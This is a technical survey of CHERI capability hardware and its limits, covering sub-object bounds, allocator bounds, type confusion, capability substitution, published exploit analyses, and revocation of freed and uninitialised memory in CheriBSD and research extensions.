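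Arrays of variable length at the end of a structure cause a different problem. Standard C had no way to declare them before 1999, so programmers declared a fixed length and allocated as much as they needed. FreeBSD still does this for directory entries. Each entry ends with a file name declared at its maximum length, but actual entries are shorter and sit one after another in a buffer. If only 40 bytes of the buffer remain after the start of the last name, the compiled code tries to set bounds for the full declared length, which is more than the capability covers, and the program traps.

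For these cases, Richardson added an annotation that makes the bounds run from the start of the array to the end of the allocation. This prevents writes before the file name but not an overflow into the next entry. Arrays declared with the modern syntax get these bounds automatically.

Some code treats neighbouring fields as one. FreeBSD's DHCP client, which obtains a network address when the machine starts, uses a pointer to the first of two adjacent addresses to compute a checksum over both. Several C libraries imitate inheritance by making a general structure the first field of a more specific one, and later convert a pointer to that field back into a pointer to the specific structure.

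### What CheriSH costs

These habits were less common than Richardson had expected. By Richardson's count, they required changes to at most about 30 files in FreeBSD's programs, libraries and headers, and about 40 in its kernel, where many drivers were untested. Container-of accounted for 6 of the files outside the kernel and about 22 inside it. A change was often a single annotation. With the changes, all of CheriBSD booted with CheriSH, and 5,371 tests in FreeBSD's test suite passed, compared with 5,373 without CheriSH. Richardson had not found the cause of the two extra failures.

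CheriSH also caused little slowdown, averaging 0.3 percent and reaching at most 4.3 percent for pure-capability code on MiBench, a collection of small benchmark programs. These measurements come from a simple research processor, and a commercial design might give different figures. Still, there is little reason to expect a large slowdown from an instruction that takes one clock cycle and runs only when a program makes a new pointer.

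Richardson compared default CHERI with CheriSH on 291 small programs that each contain a buffer overflow. When the overflow was a single byte, default CHERI caught 279 and CheriSH caught all 291. Of the twelve that default CHERI missed, five ran into the next field and seven into unused padding within the object. CheriSH made less difference for larger overflows. Default CHERI missed only two of the 8-byte overflows, because the others reached the end of the allocation.

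This leaves the fields that programmers have to mark. Richardson suggests keeping a sealed capability to the whole object, which only a trusted component could unseal when a program needs to get from a field to its parent. *Strict Capabilities with a PNVI Escape Hatch* (Li, Phaye and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a design that confines an ordinary pointer to its field and also checks its type. For container-of, the program converts the pointer into a plain number, which cannot access memory, and subtracts the offset. When the program converts the result back, the system looks up the allocation that the number belongs to and checks that it contains a suitable object at that point before issuing a pointer with new bounds.

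Such a check should also refuse the step in CVE-2023-1076, because the expected parent was missing. But the design deliberately lets a program widen its access, which CHERI's rules forbid, and it relies on hard-to-guess random pointer values instead of tags. The existing version is a software prototype, so a CHERI system could not simply switch it on.

### Pool allocators

The bounds can be too loose even if every structure has only one field. Many large programs use a pool allocator, which requests a big block of memory from the system and divides it up, because this is faster than a separate request for every small object. If the allocator returns pointers into the block without narrowing their bounds, each pointer is a capability to the whole block.

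Suppose an allocator divides a 4,096-byte pool into 64-byte pieces. CHERI allows a program to write 65 bytes into the first piece, which changes the first byte of the second. The two pieces may belong to different users. Sub-object bounds on a field would not stop a program from overrunning a plain buffer, because the compiler cannot tell where the pool allocator set the end of the buffer.

The web server nginx has an allocator of this kind. roundofthree had to change the allocator when moving nginx to CHERI so that it set bounds on each piece, because otherwise CHERI would have protected only whole memory mappings. As a result, when an nginx array is full, the program always has to allocate a new, larger one. It can no longer extend the array into the adjacent part of the pool, because the old capability stops at the old end.

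Programmers sometimes do the same on a small scale by allocating a structure and the array it refers to in one request. CTSRD-CHERI's *Bounds imprecision, sub-object bounds, and custom allocators* advises them to avoid this or to set the bounds of each part by hand. Setting bounds by hand creates a new opportunity for mistakes, because the hardware will enforce the wrong limit if an attacker can influence the size that the program passes to the bounds-setting instruction. Some kernel macros also return far wider capabilities than their callers need.

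### Rounded bounds

The compressed format in which a capability stores its bounds is another source of slack. In the 128-bit format that Richardson used, bounds are exact for any object smaller than 4,096 bytes. For a length *L* of 4,096 bytes or more, both bounds have to be multiples of

> *A* = 2^(⌊log₂ *L*⌋ − 9),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The processor rounds the base down and the top up to the nearest multiple of *A*. (If this pushes the length up to the next power of two, *A* doubles.) The step is 8 bytes for an object of 4 KiB and 2,048 bytes for one of 1 MiB.

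A structure with a 4-byte header, a 10,000-byte buffer and a 4-byte flag takes up 10,008 bytes. This size is between 2^13 (8,192) and 2^14 (16,384), so the rounded-down logarithm is 13 and *A* is 2^4, or 16. The allocator starts the structure at a multiple of 16 and reserves 10,016 bytes, the next multiple of 16. A program can write to the last eight bytes without a fault, but this does no harm because they are padding and belong to no other object. CHERI has instructions that return the required alignment and the rounded length, so an allocator does not have to work out the formula itself.

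If the compiler tries to narrow a pointer to the buffer alone, the bounds will be too wide. The buffer runs from offset 4 to offset 10,004, and neither is a multiple of 16, so the base rounds down to 0 and the top rounds up to 10,016. The resulting capability covers the entire allocation, and an overflow can still change the flag. The blogger mohakchugh points out that rounding outward is right for an allocation with padding around it but wrong for a field, because the field's neighbours are live data.

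The compiler could also put padding between the fields, but the structure would no longer have the layout that other software expects. Richardson considered this but accepted the imprecision, reasoning that most fields are smaller than 4,096 bytes. For the same reason, CTSRD-CHERI calls sub-object bounds "opportunistic". A programmer who needs exact bounds can move a large buffer into its own allocation, and sometimes reordering the fields is enough. The CHERI developers are also working on a mode that would stop the program when it cannot get safe bounds. In early experiments with the CheriBSD kernel, the main difficulty was arrays of variable length.

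### How common these overflows are

Nobody has a good count of intra-object overflows. Roundofthree writes that they seem rare and attributes the same view to Apple's security researchers, although one of the bugs planted in nginx was of this kind. In Richardson's experience, a limited amount of fuzz-testing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, found overflows between objects but none between fields, which gives this view some support.

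Running ordinary software with CheriSH was more productive, exposing five errors that default CHERI had missed in CheriBSD. Two were reads just past the end of a field, one in the memory allocator and one in an archive library, and both were harmless there. The text-processing tool awk wrote two elements past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array. A test program copied too many bytes into a structure that occupied its own 4,096-byte page, so the copy stayed within the page's bounds.

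The fifth error occurred because two parts of the system used different sizes for a C++ exception-handling structure. The program wrote past the end of the smaller version and changed the next field of the enclosing object, which occasionally made error handling go wrong. Richardson believes the error would have gone undiagnosed for years without CheriSH.

Richardson found only five errors in an operating system's worth of code, but was not searching for them systematically. They may also seem rarer than they are because of how software is tested. AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool for finding memory errors, records which memory is valid but not which field a pointer should stay within. Years of testing with it have removed many overflows between objects but left most overflows between fields. Of the five errors, AddressSanitizer and a companion tool could detect only the one in awk.

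The published scorecards do not show how well CHERI stops overflows inside an allocation. The kernel study has no separate category for overflows between fields, so the 94 out-of-bounds accesses it counts as blocked could include some that never left their allocation. CHERIoT (2026) rated the entries in a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. It classed all five entries for out-of-bounds reads and writes as reliably mitigated by recompiling, but it did not separate out overflows that stay inside an object either. Test collections have the same gap. Richardson first planned to evaluate CheriSH on a much larger set of test programs called Juliet, but default CHERI already caught every buffer overflow in it, so it could not show what sub-object bounds add.

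## Type confusion and substituted pointers

A program can also misuse memory without crossing any boundary. In type confusion, it mistakes one kind of object for another, so it may read the right number of bytes from a valid address and still misinterpret them. CTSRD-CHERI describes this as a flaw that often lets attackers turn minor memory corruption into arbitrary code execution.

CHERI prevents one form of type confusion, the use of an integer as a pointer. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) calls this a "1-bit type safety guarantee", where the bit is the tag. An ordinary capability does not indicate whether it points to a customer record or a picture. Despite its name, the object type field is used only for sealing.

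CHERI also uses permissions to distinguish code pointers from data pointers. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Integer-pointer safety vs. pointer type safety*, CHERI kernels and linkers never create a code pointer that allows writing or a data pointer that allows execution, so a program that tries to jump through a data pointer crashes. CHERI does not distinguish between different types of data pointer or between different types of function pointer.

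### A message read as a session

Suppose a chat server has two 48-byte structures. One holds a message, most of which the sender fills in, and the other holds a logged-in user's session. Because of a programming error, the server treats a message at address 0x5000 as a session. The message's capability has base 0x5000 and top 0x5030, so all 48 bytes are within its bounds.

| Bytes | What the message holds | What the server takes it for | Result |
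|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Priority, a number the sender chooses | User ID | Allowed, and the attacker picks the user |
| 8 to 15 | Time of sending, also chosen by the sender | Time when the session expires | Allowed, and the session need never expire |
| 16 to 31 | Pointer to the message text | Pointer to the user's settings | Allowed, and the server reads the attacker's text as settings |
| 32 to 47 | Label of 16 characters | Pointer to the log-out function | Exception when the server calls it, because the tag is 0 |

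If user 0 is the administrator, a message with priority 0 gives its sender an administrator's session. The third field gives the attacker more control, because the pointer to the text is a valid capability with its tag set. The server follows it and reads the attacker's text as settings, so the attacker controls every number in them. The text has its own bounds, so the server faults if it looks for a setting past the end.

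The label is harmless until someone logs out. The server then uses it as a function pointer, but the jump fails because the tag is clear, even if the attacker typed the exact bytes of a real function pointer. If the message had a pointer to its text in that place, the tag would be set, but the capability would not permit execution. The call would succeed only if the message had a function pointer there, such as one to the routine that deletes messages. The server would then run that routine instead of logging the user out.

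If messages were only 32 bytes long, the server would fault when it tried to load the log-out pointer, because the pointer would be outside the bounds. CHERI therefore catches many confusions between a small object and a larger one, but an attacker can look for a pair of types for which the access stays within bounds.

### Unions, void pointers and casts

In a union, several fields share the same bytes, and the program has to keep track of which one it stored. If it stores an integer and later uses it as a pointer, the missing tag causes a fault. If it stores a pointer and reads it as an integer, it gets the address as a plain number, which might help an attacker forge a pointer on a conventional machine. CHERI also allows the program to store a pointer to a message and read it as a pointer to a session, which is the same mistake as in the chat server.

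C also has the void pointer, written `void *`, which points to memory without specifying a type. Kernels use it to pass an object through general-purpose code to a function written for that type of object, which converts the pointer back. The conversion does not change the capability, so the hardware has no record of the original type to compare with the new one.

Li and colleagues grouped 11 of their 439 kernel vulnerabilities under this kind of improvised polymorphism, in which one piece of code handles several types. They judged that CHERI blocks all eleven, because each led to an out-of-bounds access or an invalid pointer. In CVE-2025-0373, for example, FreeBSD's driver for the ext2 file system treated a caller's structure as a slightly larger one and wrote past its end. The group is small, however, and it excludes two type confusions that CHERI does not block, the misplaced socket of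 CVE-2023-1076 and the network driver flaw CVE-2020-7452.

In one of the eleven, CVE-2023-23001, a fault can come too late. Many Linux functions return either a pointer or an error number encoded as one. A storage driver checked only for a null pointer, so it treated an error as success and set a flag recording that a power control was available. CHERI stops the driver from using the invalid pointer but not from setting the flag, which Li and colleagues think might be exploitable.

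In C++, classes can inherit from one another, and a program can convert a pointer to a general class, such as "shape", into a pointer to a more specific one, such as "circle". A static cast does this without checking the object, so if the object is really a square, the program misreads its fields. Miller (2020), in Microsoft's classification of vulnerabilities, lists these illegal casts and confused union fields as the two kinds of type confusion, and rates C# and Rust as providing complete protection against both.

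CHERI does not check types, partly because so much C code converts between them. CTSRD-CHERI adds that the rules for C++ classes are too flexible for hardware to check efficiently. For example, a circle object is also a shape, but a sealed capability has only one object type.

Sealing can enforce types, but the programmer has to name the types in the source code because the compiler does not apply this protection automatically. Suppose a component seals its session pointers with one object type and its message pointers with another. If a caller passes a message pointer where the component expects a session pointer, unsealing it as a session fails. CHERIoT often uses sealing this way between compartments, so that a caller can hold a reference to another compartment's state without being able to read it.

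### Copying one valid capability over another

An attacker can also redirect a pointer to a different object without changing any object's type. C programs often copy structures that contain pointers, so CHERI's copying routines have to preserve tags. If a program copies one valid capability over another, the copy is valid too.

Suppose a web server stores two capabilities, one to a public page and one to a private encryption key. An attacker gets the server to overwrite the page's capability with a copy of the key's, and the next visitor who requests the page receives the key. The read is within bounds because the copied capability's bounds are those of the key. No capability has gained authority, so the attack does not break the rule that authority never grows. Gutstein (2022), in *Memory safety with CHERI capabilities*, calls this "valid capability misappropriation".

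Bytes sent over a network carry no tags, so the program has to copy the substituted pointer. To make it do so, the attacker needs a bug that lets them control what an existing copying routine reads and where it writes. Type confusion can provide this control, and so can leftover pointers to memory that the program has reused.

Attackers can do the most with data pointers. They may be able to move a copied data capability's address anywhere within its bounds, or narrow those bounds, before the program uses the capability. Function pointers are harder to manipulate because they are sentries.

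In C++, a data pointer can also determine which functions run. An object with virtual functions contains a pointer to a table of function pointers for its class. An attacker who makes a program treat one object as another can make the program call a function from the wrong table without changing any function pointer. Joly and colleagues considered this very powerful because the function then runs on an object whose fields are all wrong. They compared it to a known way to bypass pointer authentication in Apple's Objective-C. Pointer authentication is a feature of Arm processors that signs pointers cryptographically.

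### What a sentry guarantees

On a conventional machine, an attacker who controls a return address can aim it at almost any instruction. Return-oriented programming uses this to chain short fragments of existing code, each usually ending in a return instruction. Sentries make this much harder, because the attacker can't forge one or use a function's sentry to skip a check at the top of the function.

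A sentry does not record where the program is supposed to use it. If a program replaces a log-out function's sentry with another function's, the processor jumps to the other function without checking that the arguments match that function's parameters.

Return addresses have the same weakness. When one function calls another, the processor creates a sealed return capability, which the called function may save on the stack. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who can direct a tag-preserving copy may replace one saved return capability with another. The called function then returns to a genuine return point, but the wrong one.

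A shadow stack would detect a swapped return address, because it keeps a second copy of each return address and compares the two before the function returns. CHERI's sealing does not make this comparison. Still, a swapped return address is hard to use, because the code at the new location expects different values in the registers and on the stack. Joly and colleagues considered such a swap for one of their attacks, but found it difficult to build and used a different method.

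### A pointer from the wrong side

CVE-2020-7452 is the only control-flow violation among the 172 kernel vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues say CHERI leaves open. It was in FreeBSD's epair driver, which creates pairs of virtual network interfaces. A program that requests a new interface can pass the driver a pointer to extra parameters. The driver treated any non-null pointer as a pointer to one of its own internal structures.

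That structure contained a pointer to a description of a network interface, which contained pointers to the functions the kernel calls to operate the interface. The driver followed the first pointer and registered whatever it found there. A comment in the code suggests that this path was meant for the driver's own use when setting up the second interface of a pair, but an outside caller could also reach it.

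FreeBSD's *Incorrect user-controlled pointer use in epair* (2020) describes a flaw that could let an attacker crash the system and might also let them escape a jail or run code in the kernel. The attacker needed root access inside a jail with its own network, or the specific privilege to create network interfaces. Ilja van Sprundel reported the flaw, which affected every supported version of FreeBSD, and the fix removed the vulnerable code path.

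CHERI would stop a crude version of the attack. If the attacker filled the false structure with numbers, the kernel would fault when it used one of them as a pointer. But the attacker's program holds valid capabilities to its memory and functions, and it could build the false structure from those, with every tag set. The capability to the structure would also be valid, so the driver could read the structure and register the attacker's function pointers.

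This is why Li and colleagues conclude that CHERI cannot protect control flow here. That conclusion may be too pessimistic for some machines, because many processors can stop the kernel from running code in a user program's pages. With that protection on, a jump to the attacker's own function would fail. The attacker would need a sentry to a kernel function, which an ordinary program should not have. The kernel would still use the false data in the structure's other fields.

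### Attacks that change only data

A data-only attack leaves every code pointer unchanged. The attacker changes data the program uses to make decisions, and the program then takes a branch meant for someone else. In the chat server, for example, changing the user ID makes the server run its normal code for administrators, so neither a sentry nor a shadow stack would help.

Gutstein examined which steps of an attack remain possible under CheriABI, the environment in which CheriBSD runs pure-capability programs. An attacker who exploits a memory bug can try to read or write code, data, code pointers and data pointers. CheriABI blocks writing new code and forging either kind of pointer. It does not block writing ordinary data or reading any of the four, but these reads and writes still need a bug that gets past the bounds checks, such as a type confusion.

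An attacker can mount a sophisticated attack using only ordinary data. Gutstein cites Hu and colleagues, who showed that corrupting data fields alone can in theory make many programs carry out any computation the attacker wants. In practice an attacker may need much less. Joly and colleagues mention that Chrome's sandbox on Windows relied on keeping certain port names secret, so an attacker who could read those names could escape from the sandbox.

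Changing data can also cause type confusion. JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari browser, stores a 32-bit number in each object that identifies the object's layout. Apple randomised these numbers to make them hard to guess. They are integers, so CHERI does not protect them. An attacker who learns a valid number and can write it into an object can make the engine misread that object.

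### Microsoft's analysis of 2020 and 2021

Microsoft's security response centre tried such attacks on an early version of CHERI. In a study published in October 2020, Joly, ElSherei and Amar examined revision 7 of the CHERI instruction set, using CheriBSD on an emulator. They also estimated how CHERI would have affected every memory-safety vulnerability reported to Microsoft in 2019. Joly and Amar presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2021, along with two attacks on JavaScriptCore.

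Estimates of the benefit vary with which protections they include. Gao and Melham's *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers* quotes the 2020 study as finding that CHERI mitigates 31 percent of the vulnerabilities automatically, and two thirds only with more advanced features. Microsoft later put the share at around 43 percent with CHERI's bounds checks and other existing mitigations, but without protection for freed heap memory.

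The first attack at Black Hat used a real bug in JavaScriptCore's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. On some paths, the compiled code read a stack slot before storing anything in it. The attacker could call another function first to leave a valid pointer to an object of the wrong type in that slot. The code then looked for a field beyond the end of that object.

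CHERI should have stopped that read, but JavaScriptCore's own allocator did not set bounds on each object. Every pointer's bounds covered a 16-kilobyte block, so the attack worked as it did on a conventional machine. Developers had already fixed this in an experimental branch by the time of the talk. With correct bounds, the type confusion would have remained, but an attacker could have used it only within the wrong object.

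For the second attack, Joly and Amar found no suitable existing bug, so they planted one that gave a script access to much of the stack through a leftover pointer. They then used a normal JavaScript operation that copies one array into another to move capabilities without losing their tags. They followed genuine pointers from the stack to a table that the program used to find its library functions. The table included a pointer to the function that runs system commands.

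They copied that pointer into a fake table, then replaced a saved pointer to the real table with a pointer to the fake one. When the program next used the table, it ran their command, which sent a harmless network message. They did this without forging any capabilities. This is good evidence that substitution can lead to full control, but weaker evidence of how often it would, because the planted bug was unusually helpful to an attacker.

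Joly and Amar listed misuse of freed memory, type confusion and uninitialised memory as still exploitable, and warned that CHERI depends on allocators that set bounds correctly. Gutstein later criticised the 2020 report for sometimes confusing the CHERI architecture with the software built on it, and for not examining the steps of an attack systematically. The criticism is partly justified, because the loose bounds in JavaScriptCore came from unfinished software, not the instruction set.

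Developers have since built several of the remedies that Microsoft's researchers discussed. The most important was revocation, which was only in a branch of CheriBSD in 2021 and is now part of the system. roundofthree reports that since release 25.03 CheriBSD's allocator also stops a program that frees the same memory twice. Research continues on more complete protection with less overhead. *FRESCO* (2026), for example, concerns larger processors that run full operating systems.

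Joly and Amar also proposed hardening just-in-time compilers, which must both write code and run it. A common precaution is to map the same memory twice, once for writing and once for execution. On CHERI, the compiler can instead keep two capabilities to the same memory, neither of which allows both writing and execution. Gutstein adapted JavaScriptCore and its simplest just-in-time compiler to Morello, and found that straightforward changes to the allocator, compiler and build system could give JavaScriptCore the same protection as other pure-capability programs.

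*Mon CHÉRI* (2024) proposes conditional capabilities to address uninitialised memory, but these are still a research extension. Defences against type confusion have advanced least. The same paper states that CHERI still needs compiler type-safety analysis. CTSRD-CHERI advises developers to program defensively and check types themselves, because no static analysis tools yet address the problem. Its researchers have tried to enforce language types through sealing, but have not found a satisfactory balance between flexibility and protection.

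### How much harder is exploitation?

Joly and Amar argued that the remaining bugs are significantly harder to exploit on CHERI. A typical attack on a browser corrupts one object, uses it to read and write any address, and then takes over the program. On CHERI, reading and writing any address would require a capability that covers the whole address space, which an allocator does not need to return. Learning memory addresses also no longer helps much, because the attacker cannot turn an address into a pointer.

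Gutstein tested this argument against attacks that criminals or spies had used. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, had described five series of exploits used against iPhones between 2016 and 2019. Gutstein analysed ten of these exploits, plus another from a separate Project Zero report on a similar bug, and concluded that CheriABI would have stopped all eleven. They all relied on forged pointers, so tags would have been enough even without bounds checks.

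But CheriABI would have made the initial bug unexploitable in only four cases. In two of the other seven, the bug led directly to an out-of-bounds access, which CheriABI would also have blocked. In the remaining five, the attack would have failed only when it tried to use a forged pointer. The attackers were targeting phones without capabilities, so they had no reason to avoid forging pointers. Gutstein expects they would otherwise have looked for other methods, such as data-only attacks.

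In one of the iPhone exploits, the attacker gained control of memory that the kernel was still using for one of its own structures, then made a system call that caused the kernel to write genuine pointers into that memory. The attacker then forged more pointers, which CHERI would have prevented. Gutstein suggests that an attacker could instead do the same to a second structure, move the genuine pointers around and change the surrounding data until the kernel granted extra privileges. Nobody has shown that this attack works, but Microsoft's planted bug shows that the general approach can work.

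The argument that CHERI makes exploitation harder is therefore strong when attackers want access to all of a program's memory, but weaker when they want one particular thing that the program can already reach. It hardly applies to the chat server, where the attacker needs only a message with priority 0, not an address or a wider capability. The difficulty also depends on the program. A browser lets an attacker's script create many kinds of objects, copy arrays and try again after a failed attempt, while a small parser that reads one message and exits gives the attacker far fewer pointers to substitute and ways to move them.

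## Freed and uninitialised memory

A capability records where an object is, but not whether it still exists. CheriBSD's revocation invalidates capabilities to freed memory, but only some time after the program frees it, and only if the memory came from the system's heap allocator.

### From allocation to reuse

In the chat server described earlier, each logged-in user has a 48-byte session. Suppose one session is at address 0x6000. When the user logs out, the server frees the session but leaves a second copy of its capability in a list of recent users.

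| Step | What happens to the memory | The forgotten capability |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate | The allocator returns a capability to the 48 bytes | Works, as it should |
| Free | The allocator marks the 48 bytes as freed | Still works |
| Quarantine | The memory waits until enough other freed memory has built up | Still works |
| Sweep | The kernel looks for capabilities to the freed memory | Loses its tag |
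| Reuse | The allocator gives the memory to a new object | Faults |

*Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein et al., 2024) describes the scheme that CheriBSD uses. A bitmap holds one bit for every 16 bytes of memory, so the allocator sets three bits when the server frees the session. During the sweep, the kernel looks up the base of each capability it finds and clears the capability's tag if the bit for that base is set. It uses the base because a program can move a capability's address outside its bounds but can't move the base outside them. An attacker can't hide an old capability from the sweep by changing its address.

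The program keeps running during most of the sweep. If it tries to load a capability from a page that the kernel has not searched yet, the processor traps and the kernel searches that page first.

Memory that the program frees during a sweep can't be reused until the next sweep ends, because the kernel may already have scanned past a capability to it. A counter goes up by one when a sweep begins and again when it ends, so it is odd while a sweep is running. If the server frees the session when the counter is at 4, the allocator can reuse the memory once the counter reaches 6. If the server frees it at 5, the allocator has to wait for 8.

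### The gap before the sweep

On a conventional machine, an attacker usually exploits this kind of bug by getting the program to reuse the memory. After the log-out, the attacker sends a message the same size as a session, and the allocator places it at 0x6000. The server then follows the old pointer and reads the message as a session. Revocation prevents this attack, called use after reallocation, because the allocator never reuses memory while an old capability to it still works.

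Revocation does not prevent use after free, which here means an access between the free and the sweep. During that time the attacker can make the server read the session's old contents, including its pointer to the user's settings. The server may also act on those contents. For example, if it looks up the user in the list of recent users, it finds a session that still appears logged in.

Filardo and colleagues compare this to extending the object's lifetime until the sweep. They consider it acceptable in exchange for speed, because attackers generally want to use the allocator against the program, and the allocator has not yet reused that memory. This argument is good for attackers who want to take control, but weaker when the attacker wants the old object itself, as with the session or the nginx bug that disclosed privileged information from freed memory.

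Zeroing the session as soon as the server frees it would erase the old contents. Filardo and colleagues zero memory only when the allocator reuses it, partly because the program could still write to freed memory through an old capability, and the allocator would then have to zero it again.

The length of the gap varies because a sweep normally starts when the quarantine reaches a certain size. A program that frees little memory may therefore leave an old capability working for a long time. *PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a benchmark program made over 130 million allocations and frees and went through more than 2,000 sweeps, roughly one for every 65,000 operations. CheriBSD can also sweep after every free, but this slows programs so much that it is useful only for debugging.

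### Hardware that closes the gap

Wang and colleagues also ran eight generated use-after-free tests. In four of them, the program used the old pointer after the allocator had reused the memory, and ordinary revocation stopped it. In the other four, the program used the pointer before that reuse, and only their proposed hardware extension caught the access.

The PoisonCap extension fills freed memory with special capabilities that forbid access to the memory they occupy. A program that reads freed memory faults immediately. In the prototype, the processor cancels a forbidden write without reporting it, and a read that follows very closely may still receive the cancelled value.

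*PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) gives each allocation a number, called a colour, and stores it in every capability to that allocation. A table holds one bit per colour. Freeing the allocation switches off its bit, and the processor checks the bit on each access, so all the old capabilities stop working at once and the allocator can reuse the memory immediately. This slowed a standard set of benchmarks by about 5 percent on average. There are about two million colours, and when a program runs out, the system has to sweep memory to recover some.

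A third design, from *CHERI-D* (Wang, 2026), stores one identifier with the object and another in the capability. All three designs are research extensions. In September 2026, *CHERI-D Reincarnate* still listed the lack of strict protection between free and reuse as a weakness of CheriBSD's scheme.

### Stack objects

Local variables usually live on the stack, in space that a function frees when it returns. Suppose a function stores a capability to its 32-byte local buffer in a global variable and then returns. The next function called may put its own variables in the same 32 bytes. The old capability still works, so an attacker who can write through it can change those variables. Revocation would have prevented this on the heap, but the stack has no quarantine.

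Compilers can reliably detect a function that returns a pointer to its own local variable. They are less reliable when the function stores the pointer in a global variable or a heap object. CTSRD-CHERI's *Stack temporal safety* explains that CHERI's existing mechanisms are too slow to protect the stack in general, because functions return so often.

In February 2026, Gülmez and colleagues left stack objects out of their design, citing an earlier judgement that bugs involving them are rare and "unlikely to be exploitable". Six months later, several of the same researchers argued in *FRESCO* that these bugs still lead to vulnerability reports of medium to high severity. They also expected AI agents that develop exploits to make full protection more urgent.

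FRESCO gives a function call its own colour and switches the colour off when the function returns. The compiler omits this for functions whose local pointers cannot outlive them. FRESCO and heap protection together add about 4 percent overhead on standard benchmarks and 10 to 14 percent on database workloads. Because all the variables in a call share a colour, FRESCO does not stop a program from using a variable that has gone out of scope while its function is still running.

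### Static data and unloaded modules

Revocation also leaves out static data, such as global variables. An ordinary program never frees these, so there is usually nothing to revoke. But a kernel can unload a driver, which frees the memory that held the driver's global variables.

In CVE-2023-35829, Linux's driver for a Rockchip video decoder did not cancel a scheduled task before being unloaded. When the task ran, the kernel accessed the unloaded driver's state. Li and colleagues use this case to show how an attacker could reach an unloaded module's data through a capability that no sweep would invalidate.

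### Memory that a program recycles itself

When a program returns a piece of memory to a pool allocator, the pool does not call the system's allocator, so no bits are set in the bitmap and nothing goes into quarantine. The pool can give the piece to a new object immediately, while the old capabilities still work. Setting tight bounds on each piece does not help, because the new object occupies the same bytes. Revocation takes effect only when the program frees the pool's whole block.

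Wang and colleagues list bugs of this kind in the Apache web server (CVE-2019-0196), the file server ProFTPD (CVE-2020-9273) and the PostgreSQL database. They conclude that CHERI would not have mitigated any of the three, although it would have stopped the buffer overflows on the same list.

Pools cannot easily share CheriBSD's bitmap. If a pool marked a freed piece at the start of its block, the sweep would also revoke the pool's own capability to the block, which has the same base and which the pool still needs. CheriBSD protects the system allocator's capabilities with a special permission bit, but that works for only one layer of allocation.

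PoisonCap compares bounds instead. Suppose a pool covers 0x8000 to 0x8FFF, and the program frees a piece from 0x8000 to 0x803F. A capability with the piece's bounds no longer works there, but the pool's wider capability still does. Wang and colleagues adapted one of the allocators in the SQLite database to use this. They had to move the allocator's records out of freed pieces and into a separate area.

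### Revocation in the CheriBSD kernel

In 2025, Li and colleagues found that CheriBSD's kernel had no revocation for its own heap. This still appears to be the case, as the notes for release 26.07, dated 24 July 2026, list changes to tracing, packet filtering, file systems and library compartments, but no kernel revocation (CheriBSD, 2026).

Developers are moving CHERI support from CheriBSD into standard FreeBSD, but their plans do not include heap revocation for the kernel either. A project summary from AsiaBSDCon (2026), a developers' conference, lists bounds protection for both the kernel and programs, but heap revocation only for programs. Davis (2026), in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, schedules the heap work for March to June 2027 and describes its goal as eliminating use after reallocation.

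According to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a sweep also searches kernel memory, because the kernel may be holding capabilities to a program's heap, for example during a system call. The sweep invalidates those capabilities, but not capabilities to objects that the kernel allocated for itself and then freed. An attacker who finds a use-after-free bug in the kernel can therefore still try to place a new object in the freed memory that the old pointer refers to.

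### Freeing the same memory twice

A double free occurs when a program frees the same object twice. A simple allocator may then put the same block on its list of free memory twice and later allocate it to two objects. Each allocation returns a new capability with a valid tag and correct bounds. If the program uses one capability to store a message and the other to store a session, the result is type confusion, and every access passes CHERI's checks.

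The effect of freeing memory twice depends on the allocator. CheriBSD wraps its standard allocator in a layer that manages the quarantine. According to roundofthree, this layer checks each pointer that a program frees. If the memory is still in quarantine, its bits in the bitmap are already set, so the layer rejects the second free. After a sweep, the capability has no tag, so the layer rejects it. The old pointer therefore cannot free a new object that now occupies the memory. If two threads free the same object at the same moment, only one succeeds in setting the bits.

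When a program frees the same memory twice, current releases of CheriBSD abort it. Release 24.05 ignored the second free, which kept the service running but left the bug in place.

Li and colleagues counted double frees as unblocked because the hardware does not prevent them. This agrees with roundofthree's result, which depended on a particular allocator. CheriBSD's check does not cover memory that a program returns to its own pool, so the pool needs a check of its own.

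### Old contents in new memory

Memory is uninitialised until a program stores something in it. Allocators often reuse a block without clearing it, so the new owner may find the previous owner's data there. A program that reads a field before writing to it will use this old data, or may send it to someone else.

On CHERI, the old contents of freed memory can include working capabilities. A sweep clears the tags of capabilities that point to freed memory, but capabilities stored in a freed object keep their tags if they point to objects still in use.

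In the chat server, a session's pointer to the user's settings is at the same offset as a message's pointer to its text. Suppose the server frees a session while the settings are still in use, and after the sweep the allocator reuses the block for a message. If the server doesn't set the text pointer of an empty message, the field still contains a valid capability to the settings, and the server sends them to the recipient as text. An attacker who controls a compartment could search new allocations for leftover capabilities.

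The stack has the same problem. *Mon CHÉRI* gives an example from a Linux encryption driver, which developers fixed in 2015. One function declared a pointer but set it only if the encryption engine was idle. It then called another function through the pointer whenever the pointer was not zero. An attacker who could get suitable data left on the stack beforehand could choose what the kernel called. On CHERI, leftover plain numbers would not work because they have no tag, but a leftover capability might.

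Many leaks are smaller. Compilers often leave unused bytes between the fields of a structure so each field starts at a suitable address. If the kernel fills in only the fields and then copies the whole structure to a program, the unused bytes may contain old kernel data, as in CVE-2016-4482. CHERI allows the copy because the bytes are within bounds. The kernel's ordinary routines for copying data to programs do not preserve tags, according to Davis, so a leaked kernel capability would arrive as plain bytes.

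### Conditional capabilities

Mon CHÉRI's conditional capabilities can require a program to write to memory before reading it. Such a capability has the usual base and top, plus an operation bound *o* that marks how far the program has written. A read of *n* bytes at address *a* has to meet the usual conditions and also satisfy

> *a* + *n* ≤ *o*.

When the allocator hands out a 32-byte buffer at 0x7000, *o* is 0x7000, so the program can write to the buffer but cannot read any of it. If the program writes eight bytes at the start, the processor raises *o* to 0x7008. The program can then read those eight bytes, but reading the ninth causes a fault. Once *o* reaches the top of the buffer, the capability behaves like an ordinary capability.

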